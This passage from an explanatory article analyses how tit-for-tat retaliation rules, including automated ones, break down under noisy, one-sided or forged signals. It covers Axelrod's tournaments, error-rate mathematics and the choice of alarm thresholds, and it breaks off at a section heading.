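# Automated tit-for-tat retaliation under noisy and forged signals

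## What is a tit-for-tat responder, and how can its signals go wrong?

Tit for tat is a rule from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A responder following the rule deals repeatedly with the same partner, cooperating at the first meeting and then repeating the partner's last observed move. The responder can be a person, a government or a computer program. It acts on a report of what the partner did, and that report can be wrong.

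### The game and the rule

The usual setting for tit for tat is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Cooperating means some restraint that benefits the other side; defecting means harming the other side, or withholding something from it, to one's own benefit. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the example of two industrial nations with trade barriers against each other's exports. Whatever one country does, the other does better by keeping its barriers, and yet both would gain if neither had any. Axelrod put numbers on the four possible results:

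| One's own move | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (R, reward) | 0 (S, sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | 5 (T, temptation) | 1 (P, punishment) |

A player who defects scores 5 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while a player who cooperates scores 3 and 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1 point each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry traces the puzzle to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker added the prisoners a little later because he wanted a story for an audience of psychologists.

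The dilemma can use any payoffs for which T is greater than R, R than P, and P than S, provided that R also exceeds the average of T and S. This second condition stops the players from escaping the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. With Axelrod's numbers, turn-taking earns each side an average of 2.5 a round, against 3 for steady cooperation. The condition matters here because a single faulty signal can push two tit-for-tat players into this turn-taking.

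Repetition makes cooperation possible, provided the players don't know when the game will end. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, because no later round remains in which they could be punished. Their moves in the round before then can't affect the last round, so they will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that after every round the game continues with some fixed probability. A defection now can then lead to losses later, so a rule that answers defection with defection can discourage it.

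Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that Axelrod held around 1980. He invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated game and ran the fourteen entries, plus one that moved at random, against each other. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto won with tit for tat, the simplest program. Axelrod then circulated the results and asked for new entries. He received sixty-two from six countries, including several that tried to improve on tit for tat. Rapoport submitted the same rule and won again.

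Axelrod credited tit for tat's victories to four qualities. It never defects first, it retaliates immediately, it returns to cooperation as soon as the other side does, and opponents can easily work out what it is doing. Axelrod counted the return to cooperation as forgiveness, but only in the narrow sense that tit for tat stops punishing old defections once the other side cooperates. It still retaliates against every new one. Leaving some new defections unpunished is a separate property, generosity, which plain tit for tat lacks.

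There is some doubt about how much the victories prove. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs working again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times, with games of 63 to 308 moves whose lengths were hidden from the programs. Tit for tat came first in about 63% of the replays and an entry by Otto Borufsen in about 31%, so different random numbers might have produced a different winner in the original tournament. Knight and colleagues also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit for tat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tit for tat finished fourteenth of fifty in an anniversary tournament of 2004–05 that kept close to Axelrod's design.

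More important here, no program in the tournaments ever had to find out what its opponent had done. The restored code shows that at each turn, every program received a handful of numbers, including J, which was 0 if the opponent had just cooperated and 1 if it had just defected. The working part of Rapoport's entry is a single line that sets its own move equal to J. J always matched the opponent's actual move, so a program could not misread that move. Borufsen's program included steps for breaking out of alternating defections, but it still finished behind tit for tat. Knight and colleagues take this as a hint that such precautions helped little, or seldom came into play, among such cooperative programs.

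### Taking the person out

An automated responder is a program that applies a fixed retaliation rule to its signals without human review of each case. Rapoport's line of Fortran fits this definition. Its signal was perfect, but outside a tournament the signal often comes from a sensor.

Suppose two neighbours in adjoining flats both like loud music but are bothered by each other's. Each connects their stereo to a microphone on the shared wall. If the microphone registers less than 60 decibels all evening, the stereo plays quietly the following evening. If it registers more, the stereo plays loudly. Playing quietly is cooperation and playing loudly is defection, so the device plays tit for tat. This works well enough as long as readings above 60 come from the neighbour's stereo. But a lorry idling in the street can also produce a reading of 61, and the device will then play loudly the next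 evening even if the neighbour's stereo was quiet.

People misread each other too, but automation removes the moment when somebody might look out of the window, see the lorry and decide to leave the stereo alone.

### Errors of execution and errors of reading

*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) studied how rival states might slow an arms race when neither can be sure what the other is doing. It distinguished two problems. In a problem of control, an action comes out differently from what the actor intended. In a problem of perception, the action comes out as intended, but the other side mistakes it for something else. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2023) keeps this distinction but calls the first an "implementation error" and the second a "divergent perception". A plainer name for the second is perception error.

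Herrera and Kydd's example of an implementation error is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war of 1999, which killed three people and injured twenty. By the American account, the planners had an outdated map and thought they were hitting a building linked to the Serbian regime. The two governments could disagree about the motive, but neither doubted that American bombs had struck the embassy. For perception error, Herrera and Kydd describe a state in a civil war that suspects a neighbouring country of arming the rebels. The state can observe the rebels' attacks but not any aid they receive, so more attacks make the neighbour look guiltier even if the weapons come from elsewhere.

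Automated responders also have implementation errors, where the code does not do what its author meant. Knight and colleagues found one in the program that took second place in Axelrod's second tournament. Its author, Danny Champion, had not given a counter a starting value, so a number from one match could carry over into the next. Nobody can now tell whether this affected the results in 1980.

Plain tit for tat treats the two kinds of error much the same at first, because it answers any recorded defection with a defection, whatever the cause. The errors differ in what the two sides know afterwards. After an implementation error, both sides have the same history, and the side that slipped can accept the reply as deserved. After a perception error, their histories disagree. If one neighbour's log records a loud evening where the other's records a quiet one, the reply looks to its target like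 an unprovoked attack. A remedy that depends on the guilty party making amends will fail in this case, because neither party has any reason to think itself guilty. Herrera and Kydd fairly complain that later research has often treated the two problems as if the same cure would work for both.

Some perception errors occur when both sides observe an act correctly but judge it by different rules. Herrera and Kydd point out that when the Soviet Union and Cuba intervened in Angola's civil war in the 1970s, everyone could see the intervention, and the dispute was over whether the rules of détente allowed it. The same problem can arise between machines. If one neighbour's device is set to 60 decibels and the other's to 55, an evening at 57 counts as cooperation by the first standard and defection by the second, even though both microphones work correctly.

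### How often, in which direction, and by whose doing

Two numbers describe how reliably a responder reads the other side's moves. The false alarm rate, α, is the chance that it reads a cooperative move as defection. The miss rate, β, is the chance that it reads a defection as cooperation. If α is 0.05, the responder will misread about five of every hundred cooperative moves as defections. Together, the two rates measure the ability to tell cooperation from defection, which Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, counted among the "recognition and control capabilities" that bear on whether states can cooperate through reciprocity.

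Noise is symmetric when errors in both directions are equally likely, so that α equals β. It is negative when errors only turn cooperation into defection, which for a reader of signals means that α is above zero and β is zero. (Implementation errors can be symmetric or negative in the same way.) The direction matters because a miss can help end a feud: one player reads a defection as cooperation and cooperates in return, and the feud may stop. Negative noise produces no misses, so it cannot end a feud this way. Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found that such helpful errors can get forgiving strategies out of a deadlock, but also expose them to exploitation. Tit for tat won again when Axelrod ran a tournament with misperceived moves, but Herrera and Kydd note that the noise was symmetric and attribute the win to the helpful errors undoing the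 harmful ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that tit for tat will do well with a sensor that errs mostly towards false alarms. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, had already shown that tit for tat's performance deteriorates drastically even when noise is arbitrarily rare.

The literature uses the word "noise" loosely. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, mean random errors in carrying out a choice. Klapwijk and Van Lange, in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations*, study negative noise, in which a partner occasionally behaves less cooperatively than intended. Both are implementation errors, and a remedy for them may not work when a faulty sensor misreports what the other side did.

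All these errors are accidents, but Downs and colleagues also listed "strategic misrepresentation" among the sources of uncertainty in an arms race. A forged signal is a false sign of defection that somebody plants on purpose. The forger may be a third party, such as an upstairs tenant who wants both neighbours evicted and holds a loudspeaker to the wall. It may also be the opponent, who wants a loud reply on record to show the landlord. An ordinary cheat wants the opposite error, and pads the wall so that a loud evening registers as a quiet one. Deception needs separate treatment because a fixed rate such as α describes the lorry well enough, which comes and goes without regard to the feud, but not the tenant, who can choose the evening.

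### Three things that people call escalation

When retaliation gets out of hand, people tend to say that it has escalated. The word covers three different outcomes.

The first is alternating retaliation, in which the two sides take turns defecting, each answering the other's last move. Herrera and Kydd illustrate it with two tit-for-tat players, one of whom defects by mistake in round 2. With Axelrod's payoffs the game goes like this:

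| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player's move | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| First player's points | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Second player's move | C | D (error) | C | D | C | D |
| Second player's points | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The defection in round 2 is the only mistake, and every later defection follows the rule exactly. The sequence from round 3 onwards would be the same if the second player had cooperated in round 2 and the first player had misread the move as a defection. Signorino calls the pattern "unsynchronized retaliations", which is apt because the two players never defect in the same round.

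One more negative error can move two tit-for-tat players from the alternating pattern into permanent mutual defection. The player whose turn it is to cooperate defects instead, so both players now have a defection to answer. Under purely negative noise, both defect in every round from then on. Each then earns 1 point a round, compared with an average of 2.5 under alternation.

In growing retaliation, by contrast, each reply is larger than the act it answers. Suppose the neighbours replace their low-or-loud switches with volume dials, and each device replies loudly enough to register 3 decibels higher than the sound it answers. The lorry registers at 61 decibels, the first reply at 64, the second at 67, and the tenth at 91.

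Alternating retaliation and permanent mutual defection need only the two moves of the prisoner's dilemma. Growing retaliation cannot occur there, because a player has no move worse than defection. The closest equivalent is a rule that lengthens its punishments, such as gradual tit for tat, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as answering successive defections with longer and longer strings of defections. Each defection in a string does the same harm, so only the number of rounds grows, whereas plain tit for tat always answers a defection with just one. A ceiling on volume would stop the growth between the two flats, but it would not stop two devices from taking turns at being loud.

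## Why does one false signal ruin play between two tit-for-tat players?

Molander found that tit for tat does badly even when noise is arbitrarily rare. In a long enough game, two tit-for-tat players lose a quarter of their points whether the sensor errs once in a thousand readings or once in a million. Even at the higher error rate, one might expect them to lose only a few thousandths. The loss is so large because tit for tat has no way of correcting an error. A player who misreads cooperation as defection defects in response, the other player copies that defection, and the retaliation continues until another error happens to cancel it.

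### One misreading, round by round

Suppose players A and B both play tit for tat, and A misreads B's move in round 2. Every other reading is correct.

| Round | A's move | B's move | How the players read the round before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | (nothing to read yet) |
| 2 | C | C | Both correctly |
| 3 | D | C | A takes B's C for a D |
| 4 | C | D | Both correctly |
| 5 | D | C | Both correctly |
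| 6 | C | D | Both correctly |

A mistaken move sets off the same alternating retaliation. Nowak and Sigmund (1988), in *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit Selten and Hammerstein with pointing out the pattern in 1984. Geritz (2011), in the lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, adds that the players stay trapped in it until the next mistake.

The table is easier to understand when read diagonally. In round 2, B copies A's move from round 1, then A copies B's move in round 3, and so on. This thread of moves, which alternates between the players, runs C, C, D, D, D, D. A second thread starts with B's move in round 1 and runs C, C, C, C, C, C. Neither thread affects the other, because a tit-for-tat player ignores its own last move. The players take turns retaliating because one thread contains defections while the other contains only cooperation.

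A second misreading ends the alternating defections if a player mistakes a defection for cooperation, because both players then cooperate. If a player mistakes cooperation for a defection, both defect in every round until another misreading.

### Where play ends up

Suppose a player misreads the other's last move with probability ε, whether that move was cooperation or defection, so the false alarm rate α and the miss rate β both equal ε. Each thread starts with cooperation. At every step, the next player copies the previous move with probability 1 − ε and plays the opposite with probability ε.

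Write d(t) for the chance that a thread carries a defection after t steps. It can carry one after the next step in two ways: it carried a defection already and the player read it correctly, or it carried cooperation and the player misread it. Adding the two gives

d(t + 1) = (1 − ε) · d(t) + ε · (1 − d(t)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · d(t)

If d(t) is one half, then d(t + 1) is one half as well, so play that reaches this point stays there. Anywhere else, the distance from one half shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε at each step. The thread starts at d(0) = 0, which is a distance of one half, and so

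d(t) = (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t) / 2

For any ε between 0 and 1/2, the factor 1 − 2ε lies between 0 and 1, so its powers shrink towards zero as t grows, and d(t) rises towards one half. In the long run, each player defects half the time.

The payoffs follow from the fact that the two moves made in any one round belong to different threads. If A and B make their errors independently, then so do the threads. Writing d for d(t), both players cooperate with probability (1 − d)², both defect with probability d², and each of the two lopsided outcomes has probability d(1 − d). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can expect

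3(1 − d)² + 5d(1 − d) + 0 · d(1 − d) + 1 · d² = 3 − d − d²

points in that round. This is 3 when d is zero and 2.25 when d is one half. For payoffs in general, all four outcomes become equally likely and the average tends to (T + R + P + S)/4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same figure and notes that two players who chose at random would get it too. They could throw away their sensors, toss coins, and do no worse.

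Implementation errors lead to the same average payoff. In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) assumed that players read each other perfectly but sometimes make the wrong move, and they also arrived at (T + R + P + S)/4. A player's wrong move flips a thread just as surely as a misreading does.

Independent errors matter less here than equal error rates. If one noise sometimes fools both players in the same round, the four outcomes still become equally likely. But if the players only ever err together, play switches between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the average payoff is 2. When false alarms are more common than misses, the probability of defection rises above one half in both threads.

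### Why a better sensor only postpones the decline

Surprisingly, ε affects only how fast d(t) approaches one half. The limit is the same whether ε is 10% or one in a million. Even at ε = 1/2, where a reading carries no information, the long-run average is 2.25.

When errors are rare, play consists of long stretches of three kinds. Both threads can carry cooperation, which earns each player 3 points a round; one can carry cooperation and the other defection, which earns each an average of 2.5; or both can carry defection, which earns each 1. An error by either player ends a stretch, so at an error rate of ε per player, a stretch lasts about 1/(2ε) rounds, which is about 50 rounds at 1% and 500 at 0.1%.

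A single error always turns either mutual cooperation or mutual defection into alternation. An error during alternation is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Over a long game, the players spend half their time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter in mutual defection. These states have average scores of 2.5, 3 and 1, so the weighted average is 2.25. Making the sensor ten times as accurate makes both the good and bad stretches ten times as long, because tit-for-tat players need an error to end a feud as well as to start one.

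The point holds for any two deterministic rules with limited memory, the case Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) consider in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*. Without errors, the players settle into a repeating loop of moves, which may depend on their opening moves. With an error rate of e, they stay in a loop for on the order of 1/e rounds before a mistake knocks them out of it. In the long run, the share of time they spend in each state converges to the same values however they began, so tit for tat's friendly first move, which matters a great deal without noise, has no effect on these shares.

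It would be wrong to conclude that every rule suffers like this. Imhof and colleagues worked out what several rules earn against copies of themselves when errors are rare, and two of them make a useful comparison. One always cooperates. The other, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its own last move after scoring T or R and changes it after scoring P or S. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their formulas give these long-run averages:

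| Rule, playing its own copy | No errors | Error rate 0.1% | Error rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2.999 | 2.99 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 2.995 | 2.95 |
| Tit for tat | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

As common sense suggests, the first two rules lose an amount roughly proportional to the error rate. After a mistake, two players who use win-stay, lose-shift both defect for one round and then return to cooperation. Tit for tat's payoff, however, drops by 0.75 as soon as the error rate rises above zero.

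Some simple retaliation rules handle errors even worse than tit for tat. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) lists all sixteen deterministic rules that look only at the last round, with the share of moves on which each cooperates against its own copy as the error rate approaches zero. Win-stay, lose-shift always cooperates, tit for tat cooperates half the time, and grim, which never goes back to cooperating after a defection, does not cooperate at all. Only three of the sixteen reach full cooperation. A designer who tested a simple retaliation rule only with perfect signals could easily choose one that fails to sustain cooperation once errors occur.

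### How long is the long run?

These results describe the long run, which can take many rounds to reach. Games in Axelrod's first tournament ran for 200 moves, according to Tesfatsion (2003), in *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*. The formula for d(t) shows what would have happened to two tit-for-tat players in a game of that length if they had sometimes misread each other. Round 200 comes 199 steps after the start.

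| Error rate | Chance that a player defects in round 200 | Expected points in round 200 | Average over all 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| 0.1% | 16% | 2.81 | 2.90 |
| 1% | 49% | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| 5% | 50% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

At an error rate of 1%, the decline is nearly complete by the end of the game. At 0.1% it is substantial, but the players still earn 97% of what they would have earned without errors, and at 0.01% the errors have almost no effect. The claim that arbitrarily rare noise ruins tit for tat is therefore true of endless games but misleading for short ones.

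Two tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation and seldom err score higher in a short game than in an infinitely long one. At an error rate of 1%, they average 2.96 points per round over the first eight rounds, compared with 2.25 in the infinitely long game. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001), citing earlier work on games of four and eight rounds, treats the infinitely long game as a close model even of short games, which can't be right for these players.

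The speed of decline can be measured by the number of rounds before each player's chance of defecting reaches 25%, halfway to its limit. For small ε this is about 0.35/ε, or 35 rounds at an error rate of 1% and 350 at 0.1%. How long that takes depends on how often the players move. The neighbours with microphones on their shared wall play one round an evening, so with an error rate of 0.1% in each direction they would take nearly a year to get halfway. Two programs that exchange moves once a second would get there in about four days, even with an error rate of one in a million, because they play so many more rounds.

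### Games that may stop, and players who discount

Few real relationships have a fixed length or go on for ever. If the game instead continues after each round with probability δ, its expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Geritz worked out the payoff to two tit-for-tat players who misread each other under this assumption. Converted to an average per expected round, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, his formula becomes

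2.25 + (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − 2ε)) − ¼ · (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − 2ε)²)

The first term is the coin-tossers' payoff. The other two measure how much of the initial cooperation survives, and they add up to 0.75 when ε is zero.

At an error rate of 1%, two tit-for-tat players get 2.83 points a round if the game lasts 20 rounds on average, but 2.42 if it lasts 200 on average. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% in the longer game brings their score back up to 2.83. The score is roughly determined by the expected number of errors in a game, which is the error rate multiplied by the game's expected length.

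Geritz and Molander reach seemingly opposite results, both correct, because they take two limits in a different order. Geritz holds δ fixed and lets ε shrink, so the game usually ends before any error occurs. He concludes that for small ε two tit-for-tat players spend most of their time in mutual cooperation. He approximates that share of time as 1 − 2δε/(1 − δ), which is about 96% for a game of 20 expected rounds and an error rate of 0.1%. Molander holds ε fixed and lets δ approach 1, so the game lasts long enough for any number of errors, and the average payoff falls to 2.25.

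Discounting, which gives each round slightly less weight than the one before, works in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it makes little mathematical difference whether δ is read as a chance of continuing or as a discount on later payoffs. But a game that stops early spares its players the later feuds, while a discount only makes those feuds count for less. Two impatient players whose game never stops will still end up defecting half the time. Their payoff as judged from the first round may therefore look good, even though by round 5,000 they are doing no better than players who choose by coin toss.

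### Players who take turns

So far both players have moved simultaneously, but in many exchanges they take turns, each responding to the other's last move. Neill studied this version, the alternating prisoner's dilemma, and scored each move together with the one before it. One error leads tit-for-tat players to alternating T and S payoffs when they move simultaneously, but Neill found that it leads to an unbroken run of P when they take turns.

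When players take turns, their moves form a single thread because each move copies the one before it. One misreading turns the whole thread to defection, and nobody cooperates until another misreading turns it back. In the long run the thread spends half its time in cooperation and half in defection, so the average payoff approaches (R + P)/2 as errors become rare. With the usual payoffs that is 2 points, which is worse than the 2.25 that players get by moving simultaneously. An automated responder that waits for the other side's action before choosing its own is taking turns in this way. Its feuds would look like permanent mutual defection from the first false signal onwards, although they do eventually end when misses are as common as false alarms.

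### What becomes of a population of tit-for-tat players

A rule that scores badly against its own copy also tends to lose ground to other rules. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, modelled a population of 100 players in which successful rules spread and each player carries out the wrong move 1% of the time. Tit for tat can invade a population of pure defectors, but once it has taken over, single mistakes set off "long and costly vendettas" among the players who use it. Players who always cooperate avoid these vendettas and score higher, so they replace tit for tat, and defectors then invade by exploiting them. Imhof and colleagues found that when tit for tat competes only with constant cooperation and constant defection, a large population with rare mutations settles on defection.

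In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, cooperation is worthwhile because players may meet again, but noise can cancel that advantage. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) examined how large the benefit of cooperation must be, relative to its cost, before cooperation prevails among players who imitate successful neighbours on a network. On a network where the benefit must exceed ten times the cost if neighbours play only once, the requirement falls to 3.4 times the cost if they play forever without errors and choose among deterministic rules that react only to the other player's last move. Any implementation error, however rare, raises it back to ten. This jump is as abrupt as the one in tit for tat's own payoff, but it does not occur for all deterministic rules. Those that also take account of a player's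 own last move keep some of the advantage of repetition while errors are infrequent.

Axelrod's tournaments used perfect signals, so they could hardly have revealed any of this. Nowak and Sigmund wrote in 1988 that a mistake that ruins play was unlikely in a computer tournament but to be expected in real life. Axelrod came to agree, writing in a 2012 article on how his project began that simple reciprocity is vulnerable to misunderstandings and botched moves, and that adding some generosity or contrition can fix this.

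## What happens when doubtful signals are counted as defection?

When false alarms and misses are equally common, two tit-for-tat players end up defecting half the time. The two rates are rarely equal, because somebody has to decide how to count doubtful readings. A designer who worries about cheats will count them as defection, which lowers the miss rate β and raises the false alarm rate α. This seemingly cautious choice is very bad between two tit-for-tat players, because a feud can only end when one of them misses a defection.

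### Unequal error rates

Play still runs along two separate threads, each passing back and forth between the players. Write c for the long-run share of cooperative moves in a thread. A player cooperates after reading cooperation correctly, which has probability 1 − α, or after misreading a defection, which has probability β. In the long run the share stays the same from one step to the next, so

c = (1 − α) · c + β · (1 − c)

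and therefore

c = β / (α + β)

The same result follows from a more general model in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026), where players cooperate with probability p after the other side cooperates and with probability q after it defects. One player's long-run rate of cooperation is q plus (p − q) times the other's. For a tit-for-tat player with a faulty sensor, p = 1 − α and q = β, so two such players cooperate at the rate β/(α + β).

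The formula depends only on how the two error rates compare, not on how large they are:

| Misses compared with false alarms | Long-run cooperation | Points a round |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as common | 91% | 2.90 |
| Equally common | 50% | 2.25 |
| A tenth as common | 9% | 1.26 |
| A hundredth as common | 1% | 1.03 |
| No misses at all | 0% | 1.00 |

As with equal error rates, rarer errors only delay the outcome, because each round now multiplies the distance from the long-run share by 1 − α − β.

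*Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2010) includes a formula for two players who react with different probabilities, so it can be applied to players with unequal sensors. For tit for tat with small error rates, both players' cooperation rate is roughly the sum of their miss rates divided by the sum of their miss and false-alarm rates. A good sensor therefore doesn't protect a player from the effects of a partner's bad one. Suppose one neighbour's microphone gives false alarms on 1% of quiet evenings and misses 0.1% of loud ones. If the other neighbour has an identical microphone, both end up playing quietly on 9% of evenings. Replacing one of the microphones with a faultless one makes the decline take about twice as long but doesn't change the final figure.

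### When every error is a false alarm

The bottom row of the table shows the case of purely negative noise, which Herrera and Kydd assumed in their model of perception errors. They left plain tit for tat out of their tournament, explaining that it is known to be unable to cope with negative noise.

Two false alarms on different threads then end cooperation for good. In this example player A makes both of them:

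| Round | A's move | B's move | How the players read the round before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | (nothing to read yet) |
| 2 | C | C | Both correctly |
| 3 | D | C | A takes B's C for a D |
| 4 | C | D | Both correctly |
| 5 | D | C | Both correctly |
| 6 | D | D | A takes B's C for a D |
| 7 | D | D | Both correctly |

The false alarm in round 3 turns one thread to defection, and the one in round 6 turns the other. No missed defection turns either thread back, so both players defect forever, even though their sensors work perfectly from round 7 onwards.

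### How long cooperation lasts

While both threads carry cooperation, each round contains two cooperative moves that somebody could misread. The first false alarm therefore comes after about 1/(2α) rounds on average. During alternation only one player cooperates in any round, so there is only one move to misread, and the false alarm that ends cooperation takes another 1/α rounds or so. The average time to permanent mutual defection is

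1/(2α) + 1/α = 3/(2α)

rounds. This formula and the figures below are arithmetic on the two threads, not results from the literature. They assume a sensor that misreads one cooperative move in a million and never misses a defection.

| Pace of play | Average time to first false alarm | Average time to permanent mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds a second | 8 minutes | 25 minutes |
| One round a second | 6 days | 17 days |
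| One round a day | 1,400 years | 4,100 years |

With the same sensor and rule, two governments exchanging daily notes would typically keep cooperating for longer than most civilisations have lasted. But about 95% of program pairs playing 1,000 rounds a second would be in permanent mutual defection within an hour. Programs that take turns instead of moving simultaneously have only one thread of replies, so a single false alarm permanently ends their cooperation. At 1,000 moves a second, this takes 17 minutes on average.

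One error in a million is also an optimistic assumption. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) looked at programs that watch a computer system for signs of a break-in. He doubted that they could get down to one false alarm in 100,000 events while still catching at least half of the real attacks. Two fast tit-for-tat programs with that false alarm rate and no misses would reach permanent mutual defection in two and a half minutes on average.

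Economists have found a similar disadvantage to speed in a different kind of model. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) compared a lower interest rate, which makes future payoffs count for more, with shorter periods between decisions. If partners can monitor each other perfectly, the two changes are equivalent. If monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate widens the possibilities for cooperation, but when the rate is already small, shorter periods narrow them, as does faster reporting of the accumulated information. This gives some support to the worry about machine speed but not to the figure of 25 minutes, because the model is about what cooperation partners could sustain in their own interest and does not assume that they follow a fixed rule such as tit for tat.

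The arithmetic rests on two assumptions that may fail at high speed. The first is that α stays constant as the rounds get shorter, although a sensor that listens for a thousandth of a second will probably make more mistakes than one that listens all evening. The second is that each error is independent of the last. If a lorry idles outside for ten seconds, it can spoil at most one reading for a device that plays once an evening, but a device that plays 1,000 rounds a second takes 10,000 readings in that time and may get all of them wrong.

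Errors that come in clusters are especially damaging because successive moves by the same player belong to different threads. If A misreads B's cooperation in two successive rounds, both threads turn to defection at once, without a period of alternation first. If a passing lorry makes the fast device misread several rounds in a row, cooperation may be expected to last only until the first lorry passes.

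### How common is one-sided noise?

These effects matter more if purely negative noise is common. Herrera and Kydd concentrate on negative noise partly because Signorino, whom they cite, argues that it is the more common kind in international settings. In psychology, Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues write in *Coping with noise in social dilemmas* (2017) that it may also be more prevalent in everyday life, and refer to *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, an earlier paper by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar. However, Van Lange and colleagues only assumed this, noting that examples come easily to mind, such as an e-mail that goes unanswered because the network is down.

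That is weak evidence, and Van Lange and colleagues themselves give a reason to distrust it. They argue that people pay more attention to behaviour that hurts them than to behaviour that helps them, partly because they expect to be treated well. People also tend to explain others' actions by character and intention, even when circumstances are to blame. They use this argument to explain why negative noise damages trust more than positive noise repairs it. But if people notice harmful accidents more, they will also remember more of them, and negative noise will seem more common than it is.

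The claim that negative noise does more harm is better supported. Reinders Folmer and colleagues report that in Signorino's simulations, negative noise hurt cooperation more than positive noise helped it. One possible reason is that when two tit-for-tat players are already cooperating, there are no defections to miss, so only a false alarm can change what they do.

A program has no feelings about being hurt, but its errors can still be one-sided. A designer can build in the bias by choosing how strong the evidence must be before the program treats a signal as defection.

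### Where to set the alarm

A player using tit for tat has to judge whether the other side cooperated or defected, but many signals come in degrees. Herrera and Kydd imagine an arms control agreement that limits each side to 1,000 warheads. Going from 990 to 1,000 is acceptable and going from 1,000 to 1,010 is a violation, even though the two steps are almost identical strategically. An observer whose count might be off by twenty can't reliably tell them apart. An observer who waits for a count well above 1,000 before raising the alarm will miss small violations, but one who raises it at exactly 1,000 will sometimes accuse a side that has kept to the limit.

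Axelsson points out that a detector's detection rate and false alarm rate are linked, because flagging more events as attacks catches more of the real ones but also flags more innocent activity. He gives the example of a rule that labels anything with a large red nose a clown, which identifies every clown but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer.

The neighbours with microphones can calculate the trade-off. Suppose readings on quiet evenings follow a bell curve centred on 54 decibels, and readings on loud evenings follow one centred on 66. Both curves have a standard deviation of 4 decibels, so about two thirds of readings fall within 4 decibels of their curve's centre, and the centres are three standard deviations apart. Any reading above the alarm threshold counts as defection. The false alarm rate is the share of quiet-evening readings above the threshold, and the miss rate is the share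 of loud-evening readings below it.

The neighbours might also move their microphones to a better spot, where a loud evening registers 70 decibels on average and a quiet one still 54. The two averages are now four standard deviations apart, so loud and quiet evenings are easier to tell apart. The numbers are invented, and the last two columns of the table are calculated from the formula for c.

| Average reading on loud evenings | Alarm threshold | False alarms (α) | Misses (β) | Long-run cooperation | Points a round |
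|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 dB | 58 dB | 15.9% | 2.3% | 13% | 1.36 |
| 66 dB | 60 dB | 6.7% | 6.7% | 50% | 2.25 |
| 66 dB | 62 dB | 2.3% | 15.9% | 87% | 2.86 |
| 70 dB | 58 dB | 15.9% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.03 |
| 70 dB | 62 dB | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% | 2.25 |
| 70 dB | 66 dB | 0.1% | 15.9% | 99% | 2.99 |

With the microphones in their original place, thresholds of 58 and 62 decibels have the same two error rates, but swapped. They are therefore equally accurate by the usual measure, the sum of the two rates. Yet in the long run the neighbours play quietly on 13% of evenings with the threshold at 58 decibels and on 87% with it at 62. Errors are frequent enough here that play gets 98% of the way to its long-run level within twenty evenings, whereas it took far longer with an error rate of one in a million.

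Moving the microphones while leaving the threshold at 58 decibels lowers cooperation from 13% to below 1%, even though the sensor makes fewer errors in total. Quiet evenings sound the same as before, so the false alarm rate doesn't change. The sensor only makes fewer misses, and misses used to bring the neighbours back to playing quietly. If the neighbours had also raised the threshold to 62 decibels, the miss rate would have stayed at 2.3%, false alarms would have fallen, and cooperation would have risen from 13% to 50%. Whether a better sensor helps two tit-for-tat players therefore depends on which errors the designer chooses to reduce.

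### Does suspicion at least protect the suspicious side?

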